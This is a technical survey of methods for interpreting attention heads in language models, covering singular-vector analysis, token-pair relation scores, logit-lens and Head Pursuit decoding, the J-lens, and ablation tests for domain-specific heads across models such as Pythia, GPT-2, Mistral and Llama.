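Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied when the singular vectors of a head's QK matrix, rather than its OV matrix, should align with features. They began with a small artificial network whose features they could observe directly. It stored 20 features in 10 dimensions and had one attention head, which was trained to attend whenever one chosen feature was present in the query and another in the key. After training, the head had a single large singular value, and its two singular vectors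 pointed along the two chosen features. In a network with 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 such feature pairs, the singular vectors lined up with all 20 pairs.

They also proved that for a single pair the match is exact if the features spread evenly in all directions, and approximate if they overlap only a little. Real features are less evenly spread, but with artificial features about as uneven as GPT-2's, the mean cosine between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75. When a head had more relevant features than dimensions, some features shared a direction.

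In a real language model nobody knows the true features in advance, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of the match. The attention score splits into one term for each singular direction of the QK matrix:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_i u_k)(x_j v_k)$$

If the directions match features, and only a few relevant features are present, a few terms should account for most of the score. The researchers tested this on indirect object identification, a standard task in which the model should continue a text such as "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to" with "Jerry". In the Pythia-160M heads that earlier work had linked to the task, one to four directions were typically enough to explain how far the attended token's score exceeded the average of the others. The pattern disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular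 values, so it did not come from a few large singular values. The largest terms often belonged to some of the smallest singular values, as in the two-dimensional example. The result supports reading QK matrices one direction at a time, but it doesn't identify the features or establish whether OV directions behave the same way.

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, did include the OV matrices. They decomposed every attention and MLP matrix in GPT-2 small and gave each singular direction a learned weight between 0 and 1. Training pushed as many weights as possible towards zero while keeping the model's predictions close to the original predictions. For the OV and MLP matrices, activations from a slightly altered prompt replaced whatever the weights removed, so that later layers still received normal-looking input.

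| Task | Directions kept | Accuracy, original model | Accuracy, reduced model | Exact match with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 8.7% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Gendered pronouns | 3.2% | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Choosing a larger number | 4.8% | not given | not given | 0.33 |

The selected directions reproduced the model's predictions much better than random directions or those with the largest singular values. For pronouns, a small part of the model's weights seems to be enough to reproduce the predictions. For numbers, the reduced model gave the same answer as the original only a third of the time, which is too rarely to call the selected directions sufficient.

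Ahmad and colleagues examined L9H6, a head known to matter for indirect objects. The seventh direction of its QK matrix gave positive values to names (3.5 on average) and negative values to action words such as "went" and "gave" (−4.4). The twenty-eighth responded to names, more strongly at a first mention, and the top direction responded to the first token of the text. These directions describe what the head matches. On the OV side, which describes what the head writes, the researchers found separate directions for "he" and "she", and they could reverse the model's choice of pronoun every time by rescaling them. This is strong evidence for those two directions, but the researchers say they have not settled the causal role of the others. All the results come from one small model and three benchmark tasks.

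Even if a direction is a real unit, its top tokens may describe it badly. Gentile and colleagues give the example of a direction that stands for a red apple. If the vocabulary has no single entry for that, the nearest entry may be "red" or "apple", and either one misses half the meaning. Taking more entries doesn't help much, because the nearest neighbours of a vector tend to resemble one another. They worked on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and replaced the list of nearest concepts with a weighted sum of a few concepts:

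$$\hat v \approx \sum_j c_j\, \gamma_j, \qquad c_j \ge 0$$

Here $\hat v$ is the write direction in CLIP's shared space for images and text, and each $\gamma_j$ is the vector of one concept. The algorithm adds concepts one at a time, favouring those that explain more of what is missing from the sum and fit the concepts already chosen. When the researchers replaced the last layer's singular vectors with these sums of concept vectors, accuracy hardly changed, although no sum matched its singular vector perfectly.

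They applied the descriptions to photographs of birds against misleading backgrounds. Setting the singular values of background-related directions to zero raised accuracy on the hardest group of pictures from 47.9% to 70.6%, while removing the same number of directions at random lowered it slightly. CLIP is an easy case because its training forces image vectors to be comparable with text. Language model training doesn't guarantee this for vectors in the middle of the network.

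Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, described the directions in a head's weights with sentences instead of token lists. For each of the 512 heads in Llama 3.2-1B, they took the top three directions on the query, key and OV read sides, treated each sign separately, and had an automated system describe the text that activated each one. The system then scored each description by how well it predicted which passages would activate the direction. In L11H25, one pair of QK directions linked festivals to seasonal events, and the OV read directions responded to Christmas and Halloween. Setting the singular value of that QK pair to zero weakened the head's attention from "pumpkin" to the holiday. Another pair of directions in the same head related to places.

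Cho and colleagues caution against treating a high score as proof that a direction is meaningful, because systems that generate descriptions also produce plausible ones for random directions. Many singular directions scored zero. They may carry nothing, or their role may be too abstract to describe in terms of words. The descriptions also require a sample of text, and they cover what the heads read but not what they write.

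### Scoring pairs of tokens

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, criticise Millidge and Black's lists for leaving out how inputs map to outputs. Their alternative, called MAPS, uses the table of token pairs that Elhage and colleagues introduced for one-layer models:

$$M = E\,W_{OV}\,U$$

$E$ is the embedding matrix, with one row per token, and $U$ is the unembedding. The row for a token $s$ shows how much attending to $s$ would raise or lower the logit of each token in the vocabulary.

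Suppose that in the two-dimensional example, "Nike" is (1, 0) and "shoes" is (0, 1) in both the embedding and the unembedding. $M$ then equals the OV matrix. Attending to "Nike" raises the logit for "shoes" by 3, and attending to "shoes" raises the logit for "Nike" by 1. In the copying head's table, the 3 is in the "shoes" row and the "shoes" column. The two heads have different tables even though their write lists are identical.

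The table also follows from the singular directions, provided that the researcher keeps both sides:

$$M = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(E\,u_k)(v_k^{\top} U)$$

Each term multiplies a read list by a write list. MAPS adds a way to summarise the result, since no one can read billions of entries.

Elhelo and Geva start by passing the embeddings through the model's first MLP block, because a token's vector has usually changed by the time a head reads it. They skip this step for heads in the first layer, which come before that block, and for Llama-3.1 70B, which gave better results without it.

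To check for a particular operation, they collect pairs of tokens that express it, such as (France, Paris) and (Egypt, Cairo) for "country to capital". The relation score is the share of pairs in which the second token is among the $k$ highest entries in the row of the first:

$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{1}{|D_R|} \sum_{(s,t) \in D_R} \mathbf{1}\left[\,t \in \mathrm{top}_k(m_s)\right]$$

$D_R$ is the set of pairs and $m_s$ is the row for $s$. For most relations, $k$ is 10, or 25 in the Llama models, whose larger vocabulary has more ways of writing the same word. For copying, $k$ is 1 or 3. To look for suppression, Elhelo and Geva negate $m_s$ so that the tokens the head lowers most rank first.

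They count a head as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15%. This is a low threshold: their set for Pythia has 32 pairs of countries and capitals, so five correct pairs are enough. But a capital is rarely among the top 10 of 50,000 tokens by accident. When they replaced the OV matrices with random ones of similar scale, no random matrix passed for any relation in five of the six models. In GPT-2 xl, 5 random matrices passed, compared with 250 of the 1,200 real heads.

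### Twenty relations in six models

Elhelo and Geva tested 20 relations in GPT-2 xl, Phi-2, two Pythia models and two Llama-3.1 models. The relations fall into four categories: algorithmic (such as a word and its first letter), knowledge (a country and its capital), linguistic (an adjective and its comparative) and translation. Both words of a pair had to be single tokens, and they dropped any relation with 30 or fewer such pairs. In Pythia this removed the relation between products and the companies that make them, which is the closest to L21H7's domain, so a search for relation heads in Pythia-6.9B couldn't have found a head that links the two.

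Most of the heads that passed were in the middle and upper layers, and each relation had many heads with different scores instead of a few specialists. Heads often served several relations. In GPT-2 xl, 38% of classified heads had relations from more than one category, compared with 29% in Phi-2, 20% in both Pythia models and 11% in both Llama models. Between 20% and 36% of classified heads suppressed the answer for at least one relation, so a researcher who finds a theme in a head's weights should always check the sign.

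Elhelo and Geva tested whether the scores predict what heads output by running the models on short prompts such as "This is a document about England". They decoded each head's output at the last token and checked whether the expected word, here "London", was among the top $k$. They did this once with the head's attention unrestricted and once with it confined to the last token, then correlated the results with the relation scores across all heads.

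They also removed heads. For each relation they ranked the heads by score and set up to 150 of them (250 in the largest model) to zero at the last position of a prompt that needed the relation, such as "The capital of France is". For comparison they removed equal numbers of random heads. These are some of the results for Pythia-6.9B, which has 1,024 heads:

| Relation | Heads that promote / suppress | Correlation, confined / free attention | Heads removed | Accuracy before → after | Accuracy after random removal |
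|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 26 / 5 | 0.95 / 0.91 | 45 | 0.97 → 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Name copying | 27 / 9 | 0.94 / 0.62 | 143 | 1.00 → 0.03 | 0.99 |
| Word to first letter | 13 / 2 | 0.87 / 0.64 | 66 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Object to category | 11 / 3 | 0.88 / 0.88 | 67 | 0.78 → 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Noun to pronoun | 13 / 2 | 0.89 / 0.67 | 102 | 0.68 → 0.37 | 0.77 |
| Adjective to comparative | 27 / 15 | 0.91 / 0.76 | 124 | 0.52 → 0.00 | 0.25 |

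The weights predict a head's output well when the head can attend only to the token itself. When it can attend freely, the correlation barely changes for capitals but drops from 0.94 to 0.62 for copying names. For example, L8H11 in GPT-2 small has a weight-based score of 0.88 for copying names, but it promoted the name only 23% of the time on "This is a document about" followed by a name. On a prompt that listed names next to copies of themselves, it promoted the name 92% of the time. The OV matrix could copy names in both cases, but the head was probably attending to something else in the first prompt.

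Correlations were lower for some relations. In Llama-3.1 8B, most were between 0.71 and 0.95 with confined attention, but the correlation was only 0.46 for the relation between products and companies and 0.44 for the one between occupations and workplaces. No head in that model scored above 0.18 on either relation, so there was little to correlate. The scores carried over fairly well to names that take several tokens. In 53 of 64 comparisons, the correlation for these names was higher than the single-token correlation or within 0.05 of it.

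The removals show that the ranking picks out heads the model needs, but they are weaker evidence about any one head. For capitals, the researchers removed 45 heads although only 26 had passed the 15% threshold, and the gap is wider in the other rows of the table. Some of the damage was also general, since removing 124 random heads halved accuracy on comparatives.

To measure such side effects, Elhelo and Geva tested the same removals on control tasks for which few of the removed heads were relation heads. In Pythia-6.9B, removing the capital heads left control accuracy at 1.00, but removing the pronoun heads lowered it from 0.68 to 0.51. In Pythia-12B, accuracy on the target relation fell by at least 32% of its original value for every relation tested. Removing random heads lowered it by at most 13%, and accuracy on the control tasks fell by up to 33%. The Llama models were harder to disrupt.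 Llama-3.1 70B still got 98% of pronouns right with 154 pronoun heads removed, perhaps because other heads or the MLP blocks can do the same work.

### Describing a head without a list of relations

A search for chosen relations can only find what someone thought to look for. To describe a head without that restriction, a researcher has to decide which rows of $M$ to read. The largest entries are a poor choice, because they favour tokens with long embeddings and may all come from one row. Elhelo and Geva rank tokens by a saliency ratio instead, which measures how much the head stretches or shrinks a token's embedding $e_t$:

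$$\sigma_t(W_{OV}) = \frac{\lVert e_t W_{OV} \rVert}{\lVert e_t \rVert}$$

In the two-dimensional example, the ratio is 3 for "Nike" and 1 for "shoes". In GPT-2 xl, the pairs selected this way had almost nothing in common with the largest entries of $M$.

For each head they took the 30 tokens with the highest ratios, listed the five tokens that each one promoted most, and asked GPT-4o to describe the pattern or to answer that there was none. Three heads from Pythia-6.9B show what the lists look like:

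| Head | Input token → promoted tokens |
|---|---|
| L15H3 | Roosevelt → 1943, 1941, 1936; Edison → 1920, 1900, 1908 |
| L16H11 | week → month, months, season; month → year, yearly |
| L22H13 | periodontal → dental, dentist; retinal → eye, ocular |

L15H3 is a good reason to keep both a head's inputs and its outputs. A researcher who saw only its outputs, which contain years, might file it under dates or arithmetic. But its inputs are mostly historical figures and events, so it could well affect questions about people.

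GPT-4o reported a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia-6.9B. The figure was 60–96% in the middle and upper layers and 20–60% in the early and last layers. Five graduate students then checked a random sample of 272 heads. In 80% of cases, they agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern. In 87% of the disagreements, GPT-4o had described a pattern that the students could not see. These cases make up about 17% of the sample, so the share of heads with a pattern that people can recognise is probably closer to half than to 62%. When the students saw a pattern, GPT-4o had also reported one 95% of the time, and they rated fewer than 2% of its descriptions as poor.

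### What token pairs leave out

Early heads can still be useful despite the low figures for early layers, because decoding with $M$ treats a head's output as if it went straight to the unembedding. An early head may write information that only later heads and MLP blocks read, along directions that correspond to no output word. Decoding such a head with the unembedding can give a meaningless list of tokens, or a readable one that has little to do with the head's function. Elhelo and Geva suggest translating early vectors into the output space with an additional learned map, but did not try this.

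A table of single tokens cannot show some operations, however many rows it has. Elhelo and Geva mention idioms, whose meaning belongs to several words together, and features that depend on position. For example, no pair of tokens can represent the information that a word came first in its sentence, which a head might pass on. Elhelo and Geva's calculation also leaves out the bias terms of the value and output weights, which add the same vector to the head's output regardless of what the head attends to.

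Each row of $M$ also describes a word in isolation. The row for "Nike" reflects only the word's embedding and, at most, the output of the first MLP block, whereas a head in layer 21 (counting from 0) reads a vector that 21 earlier layers have added to.

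## Decoding what a head writes on real text

Recording a head's output on real text avoids this problem, and the output also reflects how the head divided its attention among the tokens. Researchers can decode the output at one position or look for patterns across thousands of outputs.

### From one output to logits

To decode a single output, the researcher applies the logit lens to $h_i$, the head's output at position $i$, using the unembedding $U$:

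$$\ell_i = h_i\,U$$

To express the scores in the model's own logits, the researcher also divides $h_i$ by the scaling factor from the final layer normalization.

Direct logit attribution uses the same product but measures a head's effect on chosen tokens instead of listing the top ones. For example, it can measure how much a head added to the logit of "France" and how much to the logit of "Belgium". The comparison matters because raising every logit equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. A head can also usefully raise the logit of the right answer even if that answer is far down the head's list.

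Tracking chosen tokens across many inputs can reveal a rule that a single list would not show. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applies this method to a model that places digits in a grid. When a digit already appeared in a column, one head lowered that digit's logit for every cell in the column and slightly raised it in neighbouring columns. The head can therefore promote or suppress the same digit, depending on the state of the grid.

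Because a head's output is a sum over source positions, the attribution also splits by source token:

$$\ell_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,x_j W_{OV}\,U$$

In the three-token example at the start, this split attributed 2.99 of the 3.36 logits for "shoes" to "Nike". The split combines attended and decoded tokens in one measurement, since it shows what the head wrote from attending to each token. It can mislead in longer texts, because the information at the position the head read from may have originally come from a different word.

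### Subject, relation and mixed heads

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, introduced this split to study how Pythia-2.8B recalls facts. They wrote 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". For each prompt they tracked the correct answer (Italy), other facts about the subject (Rome, ruins) and other possible answers to the relation (Egypt, Greece). They then classified heads by the source of their contribution to the correct answer, averaged over all prompts with the same relation:

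| Type of head | Source of its contribution | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Over 10 times as much from the subject's tokens as from the relation's | Facts about the subject |
| Relation | Over 10 times as much from the relation's tokens as from the subject's | Many plausible answers, whatever the subject |
| Mixed | Neither source dominates | Both, usually favouring the correct answer |

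Some subject heads are narrower than others. L22H17 extracts "basketball" but no other sport, while L17H2 extracts many facts about countries, such as their currencies and cities. To check what such heads read, the researchers passed the real residual vector at the end of a name through the head's OV matrix and the unembedding, as if the head gave that position all its attention. A head that extracted sports for athletes extracted none for Stephen Hawking.

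Relation heads hardly respond to the subject. On prompts about capitals, they raised the scores of many cities by amounts that varied little between countries. Patching the outputs of the top relation heads did not reduce performance on average. One of these heads, L13H31, was important for both sports and countries.

A mixed head makes one contribution from the subject's tokens and another from the relation's tokens. The second often favours the correct answer too, probably because earlier layers have already copied information about the subject to the relation's tokens.

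Different types of head can produce the answer together. In an invented example, a subject head adds 2 to the logits of both "Italy" and "Rome", and a relation head adds 1.5 to those of both "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" then gains 3.5, more than either of the others, although each head raised its two tokens equally. The MLP layers also add to the logits of many possible answers at once.

Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge that the ten-to-one boundary is somewhat arbitrary. They found similar mechanisms in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B (which contains L21H7), but preliminary results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

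### True facts that the prompt did not ask for

On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still adds substantially to the logit for "basketball". The model processes "Michael Jordan" without access to the words that follow, so the early MLP layers add many facts about him to the residual vector, whatever the question is. At the end of the prompt, the subject head attends to that vector, and its OV matrix extracts whatever lies along the directions it reads. The question can influence the head only by changing where it attends, so the head still promotes "basketball" if it attends to the name.

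Chughtai and colleagues say that such heads "misfire". This probably does little harm to the model's predictions, because the correct answer receives contributions from several sources and the softmax gives little probability to tokens that score well below it. The misfires still leave traces in the model's final ranking. For "Tom Brady plays the sport of", the top token was "football", but "quarterback" came fifth and "NFL" twenty-fourth. For the Colosseum, "Rome" came third, after "Italy" and "Albania". These ranks reflect the combined output of all the model's components, and "Rome" may rank highly only because the model represents it in a similar way to "Italy".

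Misfiring could produce part of a mismatch like the one in L21H7. One of the ten relations links a product to the company that makes it. On a prompt about this relation, a subject head could write words about what the product is for. The head would then be active on questions about organizations, but its output would decode to something else. This would not explain why the head affects the answer, since words about a product's use do not directly make its maker's name more likely.

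The top of a decoded list can also omit part of what a head does. Chughtai and colleagues note that heads with several roles generally write common attributes more strongly than rare ones. A head that writes the names of both countries and obscure companies might therefore look like a country head on most lists.

### Head Pursuit

Classifying heads in this way requires prompts with known answers. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) describe a head from its outputs on a whole dataset, without specifying what it should produce. They collect the outputs in a matrix $H$, with one row per text, and try to rebuild $H$ from as few token vectors as possible. These vectors come from the unembedding, which serves as a dictionary $D$ with one row $d_t$ for each token $t$.

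The algorithm starts with an empty selection, so the part of $H$ still to explain, $R$, is all of $H$. It then picks the token whose vector best matches $R$ across all $n$ texts:

$$p = \arg\max_t \sum_{s=1}^{n} \lvert r_s \cdot d_t \rvert$$

Here $r_s$ is the row of $R$ for text $s$. Next, the algorithm refits the weights of all the tokens chosen so far, by least squares:

$$W = \arg\min_W \lVert H - W D_S \rVert_F$$

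$D_S$ contains only the chosen rows of the dictionary, and the norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The algorithm subtracts the rebuilt matrix $W D_S$ from $H$ to get a new $R$ and repeats this for a fixed number of steps. Basile and colleagues point out that the logit lens corresponds to a single step of the algorithm on a single text.

Subtraction removes near-duplicates from the list. Suppose a head writes (3, 1) on one text and (2, −1) on another, and the dictionary has three tokens:

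| Token | Vector | Score in step 1 | Score in step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | (1, 0) | 3 + 2 = 5 | 0 |
| Americans | (0.96, −0.28) | 2.60 + 2.20 = 4.80 | 0.28 + 0.28 = 0.56 |
| British | (0, 1) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

After the algorithm subtracts the "American" part, (0, 1) and (0, −1) remain, so "British" is the better second choice. Ranking by the first score alone would put "Americans" second instead. If we measure variance by squared length, "American" explains 13 of the total 15, or 87%, and "American" and "British" together explain all of it.

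The example also shows that the token list doesn't distinguish tokens the head promotes from tokens it suppresses. The head promotes "British" on the first text and suppresses it on the second, but a token can be listed in either case because the selection rule takes absolute values and the refit allows negative weights. The researcher has to check the signs in $W$ to tell which.

### Token lists from Mistral-7B

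Basile and colleagues applied the method to Mistral-7B with trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. For comparison, they took the five top logit-lens tokens for each question and kept the five that occurred most often. The labels are their own:

| Head and label | Head Pursuit | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| L18H27, politics | COVID, Soviet, Obama, Biden, Clinton | vaccine, Covid, pandemic, COVID, Soviet |
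| L24H20, nationality | British, American, European, German, English | American (twice), Americans, California, America |
| L25H14, months | December, July, April, October, February | Sunday, breakfast, Oct, October, February |
| L30H28, numbers | 9, 1, 3, 7, five | 8, 9 and single letters |

The lists for L18H27 come from the same outputs, but a researcher who saw only the logit-lens list would probably call the head a pandemic head. Some apparent mismatches between a head's tokens and its effects may therefore come from the decoding method. The Head Pursuit lists are more varied, as expected from the subtraction step, but a more varied list doesn't necessarily lead to a correct label.

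### Testing heads chosen by a word list

To find heads for a particular concept, Basile and colleagues restrict the dictionary to words for that concept and rerun the algorithm, typically for 50 steps. They then rank heads by the fraction of variance these words explain. In the two-text example, a list containing only "British" explains 13% of the variance (2 of 15), and adding "American" raises this to 100%.

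They tested the ranking on questions whose answer is a country, which make up just over 6% of TriviaQA's test questions. They chose heads using training questions, then reversed the sign of those heads' outputs. This is a stronger intervention than ablation because each head then suppresses the words it used to promote.

Reversing eight of Mistral's 1,024 heads noticeably lowered scores on country questions, while scores on other questions declined more gradually. Reversing random heads from the same layers had no significant effect. The researchers also chose heads by the average logit the logit lens gave to country names. Reversing those heads lowered scores as much on other questions as on country questions, so the heads mattered but weren't specific to countries. A likely reason is that a head with large outputs can have a high average logit for almost any group of words, whereas explained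 variance is a fraction and doesn't increase with output size.

The second test concerned toxic text, for which no complete word list exists. A language model extracted offensive words from Mistral's own responses, and the researchers used some of them to choose heads. They reversed these heads on two sets of prompts, RealToxicityPrompts (RTP) and Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET), and counted the responses that a classifier judged toxic. A value of 1 means no change from the original model:

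| Prompts | Heads reversed | Head Pursuit | Logit lens | Random heads (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTP | 8 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.02 |
| RTP | 16 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| RTP | 32 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 1.13 |
| TET | 8 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| TET | 16 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| TET | 32 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.95 |

Head Pursuit did better than the logit lens in five of the six comparisons. With 32 heads reversed, the effect extended to toxic words that had been held out when choosing heads. These words fell to 0.72 of their original frequency on RTP and 0.56 on TET. With eight heads reversed, their frequency on RTP did not change.

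Each test used ten random control sets, with the same number of heads per layer as the chosen set. The control results make it unlikely that reversing an arbitrary group of heads would have the same effect. But Basile and colleagues excluded specialised heads from the controls, so the contrast may be larger than it would be with fully random sets. All these results are for groups of heads, so they don't establish what any one head contributed.

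### What averaging and word lists hide

Each row of $H$ in the Mistral experiments is an average over the tokens of a prompt. If a head writes only at the last of 40 tokens, where the model is about to answer, its output there has a weight of one fortieth. Opposite outputs at different positions cancel. In the average, a head that writes about Britain while the model reads a question about a British king looks the same as one that writes "British" as the answer. The average also omits which tokens the head attended to. To study a mismatch, a researcher should decode the position where the model answers separately from the rest of the prompt.

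The result also depends on the word list. Basile and colleagues warn that incomplete or noisy lists can favour heads for the wrong concept. For Gemma3, they had to limit a list of sentiment words to those that are single tokens. Longer words break into pieces, some of them single letters, and including them would have favoured heads that specialise in producing letters rather than sentiment words. Company names pose a similar risk because many take several tokens.

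Heads chosen with a good list can still affect more than the named concept. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model that answers questions about images, heads were chosen using the class names of two datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of house numbers. Reversing these heads also sharply lowered accuracy on traffic signs. Many traffic signs contain numbers, which may explain the drop, but someone who knew only about the drop might be puzzled that the heads decode to digits.

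The greater difficulty for studying mismatch is that a word list selects heads whose tokens match the concept. A list of company names would probably miss L21H7, whose weights decode to food, clothing and hobbies. The country test therefore shows that some heads with country tokens matter for country questions, but it can't show how many heads without such tokens also matter, or how often tokens and effects agree across all 1,024 heads. Estimating these quantities requires choosing heads at random, or by their effects, and decoding them afterwards.

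### The J-lens

All the methods above multiply a head's output directly by the unembedding, as if no later layer would change it. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, adds an estimate of what the later layers do. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, designed it for whole residual vectors. For each layer $\ell$ they compute

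$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x^{\text{final}}_{t'}}{\partial x^{\ell}_{t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The matrix in brackets, a Jacobian, describes how a small change in the layer-$\ell$ residual vector at position $t$ changes the final residual vector at position $t'$. $J_\ell$ is the average of this matrix over positions and 1,000 texts. The lens multiplies a residual vector by $J_\ell$, normalizes the result and applies the unembedding. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the lens is the same as the logit lens.

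The researchers tested the J-lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with six kinds of prompt that require an unstated intermediate step. On one prompt, the J-lens found "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but gave meaningless fragments in layers below about 58% of the model's depth. The J-lens recovered more of the known intermediate concepts than the logit lens on all six kinds of prompt, though only modestly more on two of them. On multi-step reasoning prompts, removing the J-lens's directions changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's directions.

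In principle, a researcher can apply $J_\ell$ to the output of a single head. The resulting list would contain the words that the output tends to make the model produce, now or later in the text, including its average effect through later layers. This would be most useful for heads in the middle layers, whose outputs often affect the logits through other components instead of directly.

Gurnee and colleagues identified some heads of this kind by passing J-lens vectors through OV matrices. The "broadcast heads" they selected, 1% of the heads in the relevant layers, pass these vectors on strongly and with little distortion. When these heads' outputs were set to zero, 67% of the top 25 J-lens tokens remained in the most affected layers, compared with 86% for random heads. But the model's top prediction changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. Direct logit attribution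 would probably make such heads look unimportant.

These comparisons don't yet show that the J-lens is the better choice for a head like L21H7. The six tests used whole residual vectors, and a head's output may behave differently. $J_\ell$ is also an average over many contexts, so it can misrepresent what later layers do with an output on a particular prompt. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that the lens improves significantly when the average includes only the 10–20% of positions with the strongest effects. The lens still can identify only concepts that have a single token, and its token lists are mostly noise in the first third of Claude's layers. A variant described in *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* produces fewer incoherent tokens in those layers.

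Model size may matter too. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Gurnee and colleagues found that even in Claude, the J-lens predicted the next token less well than the logit lens through most of the network. The choice of lens therefore depends partly on whether the researcher wants to know the model's next word or the concepts it is using. L21H7 is about two thirds of the way through Pythia-6.9B. At that depth in Claude, the logit lens recovers useful content, and its lists are starting to resemble those of the J-lens. If Pythia is similar, changing the lens may alter the head's list only moderately.

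## Measuring which domain a head affects

To claim that a head affects answers to questions about organizations, a researcher has to show that changing the head alters those answers more than it alters others, and more than changing a different head would. A decoded list of tokens doesn't show whether any answer depends on the head.

### A procedure for a domain claim

A convenient measure is the margin $m(x)$, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a plausible wrong one. The effect of head $h$ on a category $c$ is the average fall in the margin when the researcher changes the head:

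$$E_c(h) = \frac{1}{|X_c|}\sum_{x \in X_c}\left[\,m(x) - m(x \mid h \text{ changed})\,\right]$$

$X_c$ is the set of prompts in the category. A positive effect means that the head was helping. The procedure then has five steps:

1. Define the categories before measuring any head, and split each into a discovery set and a held-out set.
2. Match the categories for difficulty, wording and answer format.
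3. Compute $E_c(h)$ for every head and category on the discovery set, and choose the heads to study.
4. Measure the chosen heads again on the held-out set, alongside random heads from the same layers.
5. Repeat the measurement on control tasks that have nothing to do with the domain.

The first step is to account for effects that could arise by chance. Pythia-6.9B has 1,024 heads, so measuring each head on ten categories gives 10,240 effects. A test at the 5% level would flag about 500 of them even if no head had a domain.

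Difficulty matters because accuracy changes only when a margin crosses zero. Suppose ablating a head lowers every margin by 0.5. If the typical margin is 0.4 on organizations and 2.0 on people, the model starts to fail on organizations but still answers correctly on people. The head looks specialized for organizations, although ablating it lowered the margins equally in both categories.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, chose the five heads of GPT-2 small that mattered most on 100 examples of a copying task and tested them on another 100. Ablating one of them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random control heads and 0.051 for control heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws matched the chosen five in either comparison.

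The heads were therefore important for copying, but they might have been important for every task. Huang measured the same heads on arithmetic. The difference between the two effects was 0.139, and 7.8% of random draws produced a difference at least that large. In a larger run, the difference shrank to 0.056, and 27.4% of random draws matched or exceeded it. The evidence for GPT-2 small supports the claim that these heads matter for copying, but not that they specialize in it. A smaller model, DistilGPT2, did show a clear difference.

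A control task can only reveal damage if the model's score on it can fall. GPT-2 small got none of the arithmetic questions right, so accuracy would have hidden any damage from ablation, and any head whose ablation hurt copying would have looked perfectly specific to copying.

Layer matching can't always produce a fully separate control group. The largest test in *Thought Anchors* (2025) selected most of the heads in some late layers, so the control group had to include some of the selected heads.

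Testing the heads on a second dataset from the same domain is also a useful check. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, used GSM8K, a set of math word problems, to find five heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Zeroing these heads lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points on GSM8K and by 60 on a separate arithmetic dataset, but by only 1 on general benchmarks. Drops on both mathematics datasets are stronger evidence that the heads' domain is mathematics than a drop on either one alone.

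### Effects that cancel

An average over a whole dataset can conceal a domain. Here are invented effects for one head, with 100 prompts in each category:

| Category | Fall in margin when the head is ablated |
|---|---|
| Organizations | +0.90 |
| People | −0.80 |
| Places | +0.05 |
| Dates | −0.07 |
| All 400 prompts | +0.02 |

The head helps on questions about organizations and hurts on questions about people, but a researcher who ranked heads by their overall effect would discard it. The overall effect also depends on the mix of prompts. If three quarters of the questions were about organizations and the rest about people, it would be +0.475.

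Real heads can behave like this. When Bair and colleagues zeroed L0H3 in Qwen-2.5-7B, accuracy fell by 40.5 points on mathematics and 43.5 on code, but rose by 21.3 on a pair of language tasks, swearing and rhyming. They call heads that affect many tasks universal, and filter them out before naming task-specific heads. Removing another universal head, L1H29 in Llama-3.1-8B, lowered scores by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on code and 38 on general benchmarks, so someone who tested only mathematics could have called it a mathematics head. Without it, the model often repeated one sentence on GSM8K, and on one of the two coding benchmarks it wrote the same function for every question.

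Splitting the data once may not be enough. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) studied a classifier that detects prompt injections, which are inputs written to manipulate a language model. They scored each head by its direct push on the decision, weighted by its share of the residual stream. Among harmless prompts that the classifier got right, L11H6 was the strongest head in both directions, pushing towards "injection" on some prompts and "benign" on others, so that category evidently contained more than one kind of input.

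### When a format looks like a domain

If every question about organizations is multiple-choice and every question about people is open-ended, a head that helps the model pick an option will appear to be specific to organizations.

Bair and colleagues encountered a version of this problem with WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, the same one or two heads dominated all three subjects. Ablating one of them reduced accuracy to about 25%, the level of random guessing, on both WMDP and MMLU, a broad knowledge test with a very similar layout. The average on three other benchmarks barely changed. A researcher who had tested only the biology questions could have mistaken this head for one specific to biology.

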